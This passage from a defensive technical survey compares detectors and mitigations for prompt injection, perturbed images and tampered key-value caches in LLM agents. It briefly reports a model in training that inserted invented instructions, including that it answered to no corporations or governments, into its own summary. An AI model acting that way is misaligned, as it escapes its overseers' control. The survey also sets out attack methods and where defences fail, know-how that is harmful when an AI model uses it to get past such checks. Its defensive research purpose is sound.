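The first three methods did better on successful attacks in both models, while PIShield and J-lens did better on failed ones. A single AUROC for all attacks would hide this difference. On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same overall score, 0.794 and 0.793, although PIShield is much weaker on successful attacks. The overall score depends on the mix of attacks, so a test set with more failed attacks would favour PIShield.

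The training labels alone don't explain the pattern, because the exposure probe did better on successful attacks even though its labels, like PIShield's, record whether an injection is present. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the methods in the first group measure something closer to how the model forms its response. For example, Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the external text, and the exposure probe reads the state just before the answer.

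The table doesn't establish which original method is best, because Gupta and Tembey tested adapted versions. PIShield normally processes only the document, but they gave it the document and the user's task together. They also trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo transcripts and then applied it to prompts in a different format.

Second, some successful attacks share wording that Gupta and Tembey added to failed attacks to make them succeed. This wording presents the planted instruction as authoritative. Attacks with it make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%), so a method that responds to the wording would detect successful attacks more easily. On Qwen, they make up only 53 of 800 (7%), yet the methods fall into the same two groups. The added wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the pattern, though other differences between successful and failed attacks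 could contribute.

### Blocking only the attacks that would succeed

If a detector blocks every document that contains an injection, an attacker can stop an assistant from working by planting instructions the assistant would have ignored. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with two probes. Both use the instruction's share of attention in every head, the same ratio as the focus score. An existence probe predicts whether an injection is present, and a breach probe, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects an input only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds.

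Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on Qwen3-8B with 500 attacks on a task that classifies the sentiment of a text. They repeated the test with six versions of the developer's instructions, from L0 to L5, with the strongest protection against injection at the end. The numbers of attacks in the table follow from their percentages:

| Instructions | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Failed attacks that BASIS rejects | Successful attacks that BASIS lets through |
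|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 178 | 12.4% | 8 (4%) |
| L1 | 265 | 8.9% | 19 (7%) |
| L2 | 43 | 9.2% | 9 (21%) |
| L3 | 50 | 6.2% | 6 (12%) |
| L4 | 0 | 0.2% | – |
| L5 | 0 | 0% | – |

The other detectors in the test rejected between 86% and 100% of the failed attacks. BASIS accepts most of those inputs but also lets some successful attacks through. Qin and colleagues report these misses as at most 3.8% of all 500 attacks. As a share of the attacks that would have succeeded, they reach 21% with the L2 instructions. The two strongest sets of instructions stopped every attack without a detector.

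The breach probe also predicts only the model's next response. An injected instruction that the model ignores at first could still take effect at a later step if it stays in the agent's context, so an operator might remove it even when BASIS predicts no immediate harm.

The existence probe can't replace the breach probe. According to Gupta and Tembey, it separated clean inputs from attacks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

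Known-answer detection, which asks a model to repeat a secret string, also depends on whether the injection takes control of the model. In Qin and colleagues' tests, it had an AUROC of 0.98 on two easily hijacked models and 0.50 on all three Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models kept returning the secret string even when the document contained an injection, so the injection could not be detected from their responses.

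The perfect score for detecting an injection's presence deserves some caution because Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on all six models in this test but was close to chance on AgentDojo for most models. The four tasks, which also included translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, are probably too easy to show which detector would work in an agent.

### Instructions that belong in the data

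Some instructions in a tool result help the model do what the user asked. For example, when an assistant is editing an essay, a grammar tool may return an instruction to simplify long sentences. A probe that detects only whether instructions are present can't distinguish this advice from an attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a classifier with three categories: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions.

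AlignSentinel detects injected instructions from the attention that each token of the tool result gives to each token of the user's request, in every head and layer. Jia and colleagues found that conflicting instructions generally attended less to the request. In the better of two versions, a small network processes the attention values for each pair of tokens before the detector averages the results. On their benchmark of agents in eight domains, that version missed at most 1% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless tool results. When they trained it on four of the domains and tested it on the other four, its error rates were at most 3%.

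This is a promising way to reduce false alarms, but the benchmark may make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4o generated the examples, and conflicting and supporting instructions may differ in style as well as purpose. An ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples missed no indirect injections in five of the eight domains, and its false alarm rate was at most 3% in all eight. Wording alone therefore reveals many of the attacks in this benchmark. A harder test would use identical sentences that support one user's request and conflict with another's.

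### The attention graph

Another approach treats attention as a network, in which each token is a point and the attention between two tokens is the strength of the link between them. *Spectral Guardrails* measures how well this network holds together. Its main quantity is algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix:

L = D − A

A contains the strengths of the links, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each token's links. The connectivity is 0 if the network splits into separate parts. Suppose a prompt has two instruction tokens and two data tokens. The two instruction tokens are linked with strength 1, as are the two data tokens, and each instruction token is linked to each data token with strength c. For c between 0 and 1, the connectivity is 4c. If an injection reduces c from 0.5 to 0.05, the connectivity falls from 2 to 0.2.

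*Spectral Guardrails* claims to prove that a successful injection must cause this kind of collapse. A probe that combines several such measurements had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where wording was least useful for spotting attacks, it scored 0.965, only slightly better than the 0.951 of a simple method based on word frequencies. The attacks were in the user's message, so these tests don't show how well the probe works on long tool outputs. Topological detectors measure other features of the same kind of network, such as how many separate parts or loops remain as weaker links are removed.

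### When a probe learns the dataset

A probe can score well without learning anything about injections. If all the harmless training examples are encyclopaedia articles and all the attacks are emails, it can classify every example correctly by recognising emails. It would then flag every harmless email in use.

Kawasaki and Lee saw a sharp drop of this kind in classifiers they trained on the last layer's activations. AUROCs were between 0.87 and 0.99 on new examples from the same dataset but averaged 0.58 on other datasets. The classifier trained on LLMail-Inject scored 0.99 on that dataset but between 0.54 and 0.59 on the other three. This may be partly because they made the harmless LLMail-Inject examples by having GPT-4o-mini remove the injection from each attack email, which could leave unusually short or broken text for the classifier to recognise.

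The drop may be smaller for a carefully trained probe. PIShield uses an intermediate layer, and Zou and colleagues found that the last layer wasn't the best choice. They also trained on texts of varied lengths and tested on several datasets not used in training. The last-layer classifiers' failure is a reason to test PIShield on new data, but it doesn't show that PIShield would fail in the same way.

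Gupta and Tembey cite two other studies that point to the same problem. Fomin found that activation probes could rely on differences between datasets, and that they performed substantially worse on a dataset left out of their training. In a case study of a single model, Li, Fan and Zhuang examined a probe for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. They found that the length, position or appearance of the content could explain the probe's high score.

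These findings suggest that a better way to test a probe is to leave out one complete dataset at a time, train on the rest and measure the AUROC on the one left out. The harmless controls should match the attacks in length, source and format, and should include legitimate instructions. Gupta and Tembey matched the format by putting all their attacks and controls in the same template, because a change in format alone can alter activations and attention.

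### The access and computing power these methods need

Attention Tracker, AttnDA, BASIS and AlignSentinel need the attention weights of the model they protect, and task-drift and exposure probes need its activations. Customers of a closed model normally can't get either, although the provider could run such a detector itself. Customers can still use PIShield because it only has to predict whether a document contains an instruction. They can run the document through a small open-weight model first and send it to the closed model only if the probe finds no instruction. The result doesn't show whether the closed model would obey an instruction in the document.

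The attention-based methods also need the exact token positions of the instruction and the data. An error of one token at the boundary can distort the measurement, as in the published Attention Tracker code. In a long agent session, the software must track these boundaries through every message and tool result.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle. Fast attention software doesn't keep the full table of attention weights, so operators usually have to switch to "eager" attention, which stores a weight for every pair of tokens in every head. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens, while a classifier that read activations used only 2.2 GB. The extra memory grows roughly with the square of the input length, so the additional 7.9 GB would become about 126 GB at 8,192 tokens.

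Attention Tracker and AttnDA use only the weights from the last token, so custom software could avoid most of this overhead. It could also help BASIS. AlignSentinel needs the weights between every token of the tool result and every token of the request, so custom software would reduce its overhead less.

Newer architectures also give these methods fewer layers to measure. In Qwen3.6-35B, Gupta and Tembey could read full attention weights in only every fourth layer. Their version of Attention Tracker used 19 heads from those layers and still had an AUROC of 0.949 on successful attacks, so the method can work without the other layers. But an operator who changes models has to select the heads and set the threshold again.

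## Detect perturbed media and altered caches

Most of the detectors described so far search text for instructions, but a perturbed photograph contains none and an altered cache doesn't appear in the input. Detecting these attacks therefore has to rely on other signs, such as an answer that changes when the image changes slightly or a cached block that no longer matches its record.

### Existing detectors on perturbed web pages

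In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 detectors on six attacks against web agents, which browse sites for a user. Four add text to a page, for example in a pop-up or a forum post. The other two perturb pixels. WebInject tunes the pixels of a whole page using the agent's own model. VWA-Adv alters a product photo so that a captioning model writes a misleading description, which the agent then reads. Liu and colleagues call all six prompt injection, but the two pixel attacks are embedding-level by this report's definition.

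The table shows the share of images that the main image detectors flagged:

| Detector | Screenshots with added text | WebInject screenshots | VWA-Adv photos | Harmless screenshots | Harmless photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 75–94% | 0% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| JailGuard | 4–8% | 5.4% | 13.1% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 | 11–58% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
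| Classifier on image embeddings | 0–14% | 2.2% | 8.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Alarm from any detector | 84–100% | 12.8% | 28.9% | 16.8% | 4.4% |

GPT-4o found most of the added text but missed all 500 WebInject screenshots. Flagging an image whenever any detector raised an alarm didn't help, because the combined detectors flagged a larger share of harmless screenshots than of WebInject ones. The combination did somewhat better on single photos.

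The benchmark also tested text detectors on captions that another model wrote for perturbed images. Of the 298 captions produced by VWA-Adv, 94 contained an explicit instruction. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o about the text, flagged 40% of those, and DataSentinel flagged 10%. Of the 204 captions without an instruction, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 8% and the other four detectors flagged none. Text detectors can therefore catch some perturbed images, but mainly when the captioning model has turned the perturbation into an instruction.

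*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that WAInjectBench has no matched pairs of attacked and clean pages, so a detector could score well by noticing unrelated differences between them. This gives reason to doubt the high scores for added text. It is less likely to explain the failure on WebInject, since unrelated differences would usually make detection easier.

None of the 12 detectors measures attention, and the benchmark has no audio. The tests of Attention Tracker and similar detectors described earlier used injected text, so they don't show how those detectors respond to a perturbed image either.

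### Why a low focus score can't name the cause

An attention-based detector might well react to some perturbed images. Li and colleagues found that the tuned image drew most of the attention in LLaVA-1.5. If we treat the start of the prompt as the instruction and the image as the data, the focus score calculated from their figures is 0.79 for the clean image and 0.07 for the tuned one. These scores are only a rough guide because they average over many heads, while Attention Tracker would use a few selected ones.

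A clean image can produce almost the same score. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens with attention scores of 2, and LLaVA-1.5's 576 image vectors each have a score of 0. The focus score is then 147.8 / 723.8, or 0.20. If the user asks about small print and the image vectors match the head's query better, each scoring 1, the focus score drops to 0.09.

A low score therefore indicates that attention has moved to the image. The cause could be tuned pixels, an instruction printed in the image, or a question that requires looking closely at the image. A high score doesn't rule out an attack, since one tuned only to produce a particular output may not affect these heads.

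### Compare answers to altered copies

A tuned perturbation often depends on exact pixel values, while the content of an ordinary photograph stays recognizable after slight blurring, resizing, compression or noise. JailGuard therefore makes several altered copies of an image, prompts a model to describe each one, and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much.

Most of the added computation comes from the extra model call for every copy. Comparing the answers takes much less. Liu and Lao's wording-based check processed 6,615 pairs in about five minutes on an ordinary processor. JailGuard also disrupts normal use by wrongly flagging some harmless images, 3% to 5% of them in WAInjectBench.

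JailGuard may have failed on WebInject partly because Liu and colleagues ran it on MiniGPT-4, while WebInject tunes its pixels on the agent's model. If the perturbation has no effect on MiniGPT-4, all the descriptions will match. Running JailGuard on the agent's own model might catch more attacks, but the benchmark didn't test this.

Some perturbations also remain effective after the media is altered. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) perturbed product photos on 60 shop pages, then shrank, compressed and enlarged them, as a website might. The attack still made the agent choose the wrong product on 31 pages, compared with 37 before the processing. On most of those pages, the agent would make the same wrong choice both times, so comparing its choices would show no difference.

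An investigator also learns little about the attacker's aim from an alarm. In Liu and Lao's experiment, perturbed images changed most answers but almost never delivered the attacker's message. Unstable answers are evidence of a disturbance, but the investigator still has to find out whether it served a purpose.

### Measure the disturbance inside a vision model

Comparing embeddings instead of written answers avoids generating several descriptions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, do this with CLIP, a type of model that gives images and texts embeddings in a shared space. They compare each image with a fixed set of general phrases and record how well it matches each one. They also measure how stable the image's embedding is under small shifts, mild blur and changes in contrast:

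S(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ z(x) · z(aᵢ(x))

Here z(x) is the image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and aᵢ(x) is the ith altered copy. S is the average cosine similarity between the original and its copies, so a lower value means a less stable image. A small classifier combines S with 42 other measurements, including how far the matches differ from those of clean images.

The experiments used three collections of small photographs and three versions of CLIP. After training on one type of attack, the detector had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.998 on four other types. When the attacks took the detector into account, its average AUROC fell to 0.79 on one collection and 0.84 on another. Four older detectors that measure distances between embeddings averaged 0.65 to 0.75 in the same test.

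The full detector took about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with 13 milliseconds without the altered copies. The copies seem worth the extra time. In one set of tests, adding the stability measurements to the basic ones raised the share of attacks caught from 74% to 88% at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the complete detector caught 93%. But if one image in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of the complete detector's alerts would be real.

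These results also come from a setting unlike a chatbot or agent. The attacks made CLIP assign a photograph to the wrong category, and the detector used the same CLIP model that the attacker had targeted. Success on small photographs may not carry over to web pages. WAInjectBench tested a simpler method, a classifier on CLIP embeddings, and its detection rate on WebInject was only 2.2%.

A probe could instead read the internal values of the model that answers the user. In PIP, a method described by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the defender asks a large vision-language model an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention pattern, which requires access to the model's attention weights. The defender always supplies the question, so the user's request can't cause the shift in attention. This removes one source of ambiguity in the focus score.

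### Ask an independent model

A second model from another family can describe the same image, and software can check for important details that appear in only one description, such as a web address or a request for payment. This can expose a perturbation because one tuned on a single model often fails on others, as Chang and colleagues' noise usually did.

The comparison can also help distinguish the two attacks. If both models' outputs include the same order printed in the picture, the case is probably a prompt injection. If only the output of the agent's model includes an unexpected payment form and a person sees none in the picture, a perturbation is more likely, though the model could also have hallucinated the form.

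BLIP-2's stability seems to depend on the attack. Its answers never changed in Liu and Lao's experiment, but a version of BLIP-2 produced VWA-Adv's misleading captions in WAInjectBench. A second model used for checking therefore also needs testing against perturbations tuned on that model.

The method needs at least one extra model call per image. False alarms could affect normal use more than the extra call does, because two models often mention different details of a clean picture. Liu and Lao did not test BLIP-2 as a detector, so their results include no false alarm rate for this kind of check.

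### Purify the image before the model reads it

Purification tries to remove a perturbation without first deciding whether there is one. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to rebuild a plausible picture. The noisy version is

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a smaller value of a means more noise. Suppose a is 0.64 and colour values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation at the usual 8/255 budget shrinks to about 0.05, a twelfth of the noise's standard deviation of 0.6, so little of it is likely to survive. One at 64/255 shrinks only to about 0.40. Small letters can disappear in the same way, because the diffusion model has to guess what was there.

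Lin and colleagues tested this on an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, which had to choose a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, enough for a person to notice. The agent chose correctly on 93% of clean pages without a defence. The table shows the effect of four defences:

| Defence | Accuracy lost on 200 clean pages | Correct on 60 attacked pages, attacker unaware of the defence | Correct, attacker aware of it |
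|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion clearly did better than compression for a similar loss of accuracy. The figures in the last column are upper limits, because purifiers are hard to attack directly and a better attack might lower the figures further. With only 60 pages, each percentage is also uncertain by about 10 points either way.

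How much purification lowers scores on clean images depends heavily on how the purifier handles size. The usual method shrinks the image to 256 × 256 pixels first, which lowered the agent's score on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points when using the most common answer from 20 purifications of each photograph, and by 10.8 points when using the average score of four runs.

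Repeated runs also add time. On a high-end H100 processor, one run took 1.05 seconds on a shop page and 1.41 seconds on a photograph. Four runs per page would take about 4 seconds, and 20 runs per photograph about 28 seconds, unless the operator runs them in parallel. *CoDefend* (2025), which trains a diffusion model on pairs of clean and perturbed images, describes purification as computationally lightweight. That may be true compared with retraining the main model, but the description fits poorly when purification could add 28 seconds to a request.

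Purifying only the suspicious parts would be useful, but the perturbation may be hard to detect. SSNI, another purifier in the study, estimates how much noise each image needs. On photographs with smooth perturbations, its estimate rose by only about 1%. A fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean pages by the same amount kept the agent correct on 75% of attacked pages, compared with 57% for SSNI. Cleaning only the background wouldn't help either. Lin and colleagues found that attacks confined to the strokes of the text worked on 64% of images, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area elsewhere.

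A developer could turn purification into a detector by checking whether it changes the agent's choice. Divide-and-Conquer's 3-point loss in accuracy means that it changed at least 3% of choices on those clean pages, and the detector would raise a false alarm for each. Lin and colleagues measured only the agent's accuracy and did not test purification as a detector.

### Check, separate and recompute the cache

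An integrity check can detect direct changes to a cache, which none of the image checks covers. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes one for vLLM that calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, when a shared block is complete. The software calculates the hash again every time a request reuses the block. If the two hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it.

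The check has to copy and process the whole block each time. In the larger gpt-oss model, which caches 1,024 two-byte numbers per token in each of 36 layers, a shared 2,000-token passage takes up to 147 MB. A change made while a request is already using the block would also go undetected until the next reuse. This matters for History Swapping, in which Ganesh and colleagues replaced entries during an active conversation.

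A hash check also can't detect harmful cache entries that the model computed from hostile input, as in HijackKV and Persistent Visual Memory Injection, because the hash matches every time. The direction that Dobre and colleagues found in persistent attacks doesn't yet solve this, because measuring it requires a clean copy of the image.

Isolation is a separate defense that limits which cache entries each request can read. *KVGuard* (2026) keeps a small record of which requests may use each cache block and which of the block's entries the model has filled in. It covered all 29 past cache bugs collected from vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, and found eight new violations without a false alarm. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it increased the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang.

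These measurements concern software bugs, and the tool is intended for testing and debugging. It might also catch Wang and colleagues' BlockJack attack, which makes one user's request read another user's block. But it could do so only if the permission record stayed intact and the check ran after the fault, and *KVGuard*'s bug tests don't establish either condition.

Giving every user a separate cache would stop HijackKV from reaching other users, because the attack depends on a shared cache. This is an inference from how the attack works. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well separate caches work or how much computing time they would add. Separate caches also would not protect a user from a hostile image in their own conversation.

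They did measure recomputation. The table gives the share of attacks that still produced the attacker's answer, with the cost relative to the cheapest setting. One method combined two existing rules for choosing which entries to recompute, and the other chose the entries that received the most attention from the user's question:

| Reused entries recomputed | Existing rules: attack success | Existing rules: cost | Attention: attack success | Attention: cost |
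|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00× | 49.5% | 1.15× |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84× | 35.5% | 2.06× |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63× | 22.5% | 2.97× |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53× | 13.0% | 4.02× |

Using attention to choose which entries to recompute is worthwhile at 20%, but has no advantage by 80%. Recomputation doesn't harm the answers. In a related test, reusing every entry reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 58%, and recomputing half of them restored it to 72–73%. Two existing defences that delete part of the cache were much less effective, leaving an attack success rate of 79% even after removing half the entries.

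Zhang and colleagues also propose refusing to reuse a passage if a partial recomputation shows that its entries have changed too much. They haven't tested this detector, and the threshold could be hard to set because the same passage produces different entries after different harmless text. The loss of accuracy from ordinary reuse suggests that these differences can be large.

Recomputing everything from clean text completely removes the old cache's influence, as Dobre and colleagues' cache swaps showed for their attack. But it takes the time that reusing the cache would have saved. An operator might therefore recompute only for suspicious cases and for actions such as payments, where accuracy matters more than speed.

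The table sets the main detection results for prompt injection beside those for the two forms of embedding-level attack:

| | Prompt injection | Embedding-level attack in an image | Embedding-level attack through the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A readable instruction, or its effect on actions, attention or activations | Answers or embeddings that change under small alterations, or disagreement between models | A changed hash, a forbidden block, or an answer that changes after recomputation |
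| Access needed | The text, or the ability to rerun the agent; model weights for most probes | The original image and extra model calls; internal values for probes | Control of the serving software |
| Strongest evidence | MELON let 0.24% of attacks succeed on AgentDojo, with false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks | Vashagh and Razavi-Far report AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.998 on unfamiliar attacks, in small photographs | *KVGuard* covered 29 of 29 past software bugs with no false alarms |
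| Main failure | Harmless instructions cause false alarms, which outnumber real alerts when attacks are rare | No single detector flagged more than 6% of WebInject screenshots in Liu and colleagues' benchmark | Hashes and permissions look correct when the model computed the entries from hostile input |

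## Choose defences and test them

Every detector described so far misses some attacks, so a developer also has to plan for the ones that get through. Some defences work only if the model resists the attack or a reviewer recognises it. Others restrict what the model can do, and those limits hold even if nobody notices the attack. The table follows from how the defences work, and researchers have tested only parts of it:

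| Defence | What has to go right | Does it cover tuned images? | Does it stop a manipulated answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (StruQ, SecAlign, instruction hierarchy) | The model ignores the instruction | Not if the training used only text | Yes, when the model resists |
| Marking data by its source | The model acts on the mark | Doubtful | Yes, when the model resists |
| Approval by a person or a second model | The reviewer recognises a harmful action | Yes, if the attack leads to an action | No |
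| CaMeL | The source labels and policies are correct | Yes, if the image never reaches the planning model | No |
| Sandboxes and restricted permissions | The limits cover the harmful action | Yes, if the attack leads to an action | No |

### Train the model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ and SecAlign, the two defences that ASTRA attacked, reserve special tokens to mark where the instruction ends and the data begins. According to Pandya and colleagues, StruQ starts with a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. The developers train it to do what the user asks on clean examples, and to ignore a second instruction when one is hidden in the data. A filter deletes the reserved tokens from incoming text, so an attacker can't end the data section early by typing the same marker.

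SecAlign uses similar markers and a similar filter, but it starts with a model that already follows instructions and gives it pairs of answers to the same poisoned input. The preferred answer, y₊, does what the user asked, and the rejected answer, y₋, obeys the injection. Training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

where π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This method is called Direct Preference Optimization.

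Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer, the loss falls only to 0.66. If training also cuts the probability of the rejected answer to a thousandth of its starting value, the loss falls to 0.38. SecAlign therefore rewards the model directly for becoming less likely to obey the injection, while StruQ trains it only on the right answer. This may be why SecAlign did better in the original evaluations, where GCG succeeded in about 60% of cases against StruQ and almost never against SecAlign.

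Pandya and colleagues attacked SecAlign with the same number of tuned tokens as the original evaluation. Their GCG runs succeeded far more often than that evaluation reported, and ASTRA succeeded more often still. They let the attacker put tokens before the instruction as well as after it, which may explain part of the difference.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank instructions by who gave them, belongs to the same family of defences. OpenAI hasn't released the implementation, so Pandya and colleagues didn't attack it, and their results are only indirect evidence about it.

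Training on text may not protect a model against images with tuned pixels. An image's vectors may match no token in the vocabulary, so a filter for reserved tokens has nothing to delete. The training examples also teach the model how to handle a misplaced instruction, but tuned noise contains no instruction. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL ignored nearly all printed instructions but had almost no defence against noise tuned on its own weights. The tests didn't cover StruQ or SecAlign, but they show that a model can resist one attack and not the other. Developers could add perturbed images to the training data, although making each one takes a separate search, and a model that learns to resist one kind of noise may still fail against another.

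### Mark data by its source

Spotlighting gives the model a stronger sign of where text came from. It requires no retraining, so customers of closed models can use it too. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The simplest puts delimiters around the untrusted text, another inserts a marker character between all its words, and the third encodes the whole passage, for example in Base64. In each version, the developer instructs the model to treat text in this form as data and not to obey any orders in it.

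Spotlighting can place a marker character throughout a passage, whereas a delimiter appears only at the edges. This should help against role confusion, in which a passage's style influences the model more than its label does. Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut attack success rates from above 50% to below 2% on GPT models. Encoding the passage works only with models that can decode it reliably, and weaker models may lose accuracy on the user's task.

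ASIDE marks data tokens by rotating their embeddings. For example, if an embedding has only two entries, (3, 1), a quarter turn changes it to (−1, 3). Both vectors have length √10, but their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the word's embedding as data is perpendicular to its embedding as an instruction.

A developer could rotate image vectors in the same way, but this would probably do little against an attacker who has the weights. The rotation is a fixed calculation, so the attacker can include it when working out how each pixel affects the output. The image would be correctly labelled but could still push the model towards the attacker's answer.

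Marks also have to survive when software rewrites the text. An agent that runs short of space replaces its conversation with a summary, which may then count as the model's own words even if it draws on outside text. Willison (2026) highlights a case from OpenAI in which a model in training added invented instructions to its own summary, including that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's later work and described the behaviour as extremely rare. But if a web page had supplied those instructions, the summary would have removed their label as outside text. Researchers have also found that models are more likely to follow instructions in what appears to be their own earlier reasoning. Developers should therefore label a summary or saved memory as untrusted if any of its sources were.

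### Limit what a compromised model can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that a model which reads untrusted data may do what the data tells it. It therefore splits the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the latest invoice to their accountant:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address in the user's contacts and sends the email.
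2. If a step requires reading untrusted text, for example to find the due date, a second model does it. This model has no tools and can only return a value for the program to use.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against fixed policies. It stops the call or asks the user if a policy forbids it.

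If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the second model may well follow it, but that model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that forwards files. An attacker could still corrupt a value. For instance, if the program took the accountant's address from an email instead of the contacts, the attacker could try to substitute another address. The software would then detect that the recipient came from an untrusted source, and a suitable policy would block the email.

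In the revised version of its paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version reported 67% for CaMeL. "Provable" means that tool calls must obey the policies if the software works correctly, but the policies may still be unwise and some values may be false. The design works badly for requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the planner can't write the program without reading the list. Tasks of this kind also set off MELON's false alarms.

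The policy check should also limit the damage from an embedding-level attack, because the check depends on where a value came from, not on what was in the file. A perturbed invoice can corrupt what the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. This protection fails if the perturbed image reaches the planning model, which might happen when the user attaches it to a request and the system trusts the whole request. A poisoned key-value cache could also affect the planner if the service reuses cached passages across users. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL against prompt injection, so these claims about perturbed images and poisoned caches are inferences.

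Simpler limits follow the same principle. Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can leak private data if an attack takes control of it, and removing any one of them prevents this. He thinks the way to send data out is the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by restricting outbound network requests. OpenAI's head of security describes it as a tool for people at higher risk, who may accept losing some functions.

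Developers usually limit a coding agent by running it in a sandbox, an environment such as a container or virtual machine that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Passwords, access keys and personal folders should stay outside the sandbox. Google has announced a similar design for its Gemini Spark assistant, in which each task runs in a new virtual machine, a gateway filters the traffic, and the agent never sees the user's credentials. Developers can combine these limits with training, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* from November 2025 lists both.

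These limits work only if their boundaries hold, and several failed in 2026. Claude Cowork and the email assistant Superhuman both restricted where data could go, but each allowed a domain where outsiders could also receive data. In the project behind the coding tool Cline, the agent that sorted bug reports had no access to the keys for publishing software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that had them. An attacker used that store to publish an unauthorised release. Developers should therefore identify everything a restricted agent can write to and what later reads it.

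Permissions matter even when nobody hides an instruction. Attackers took over Instagram accounts in 2026 by openly asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to new email addresses. No injection detector would have helped, because the request came from the user and the chatbot had the authority to carry it out.

### Ask for approval before acting

A person who has to approve each action can stop both kinds of attack, but only if they recognise that the action is harmful. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers using Claude Code, its coding agent. During each session, the testers replaced one routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

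Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action and blocks those that exceed the user's request or seem to come from hostile content. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is a strong argument against asking people to approve every step, although it comes from the company that makes the product. A reviewer that blocked every action would stop 100% of the dangerous commands, so the share of safe actions blocked matters just as much.

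Multiplying the error rates of two defences gives the combined rate only if their errors are independent. Suppose an attack takes over the main model in 2% of cases and the reviewer misses 11% of harmful actions. If the errors are independent, 0.22% of attacks cause harm. But text that deceives the main model may also deceive the reviewer. In the worst case, the reviewer misses every harmful action the attack causes, and the rate stays at 2%. A sandbox doesn't share this weakness because it doesn't interpret the text.

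The reviewer can also do harm. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends a sandbox for agents that run unattended.

Human approval probably works better when the system asks rarely. A developer could reserve it for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Ordinary software should copy the recipient, amount or file from the tool call into the approval request, because a manipulated model might describe the action misleadingly.

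### When the answer itself does the harm

Some attacks need no tool call because they only change the model's answer. A tuned image can make an assistant recommend the attacker's stock, and a readable injection can plant a false claim in a summary. In both cases the model is allowed to read the file and write the answer, so a sandbox has no action to block. CaMeL's policies don't establish whether a value is true. If the user buys the stock, the harmful action happens outside the system. OpenAI warns that in Lockdown Mode an injection "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response".

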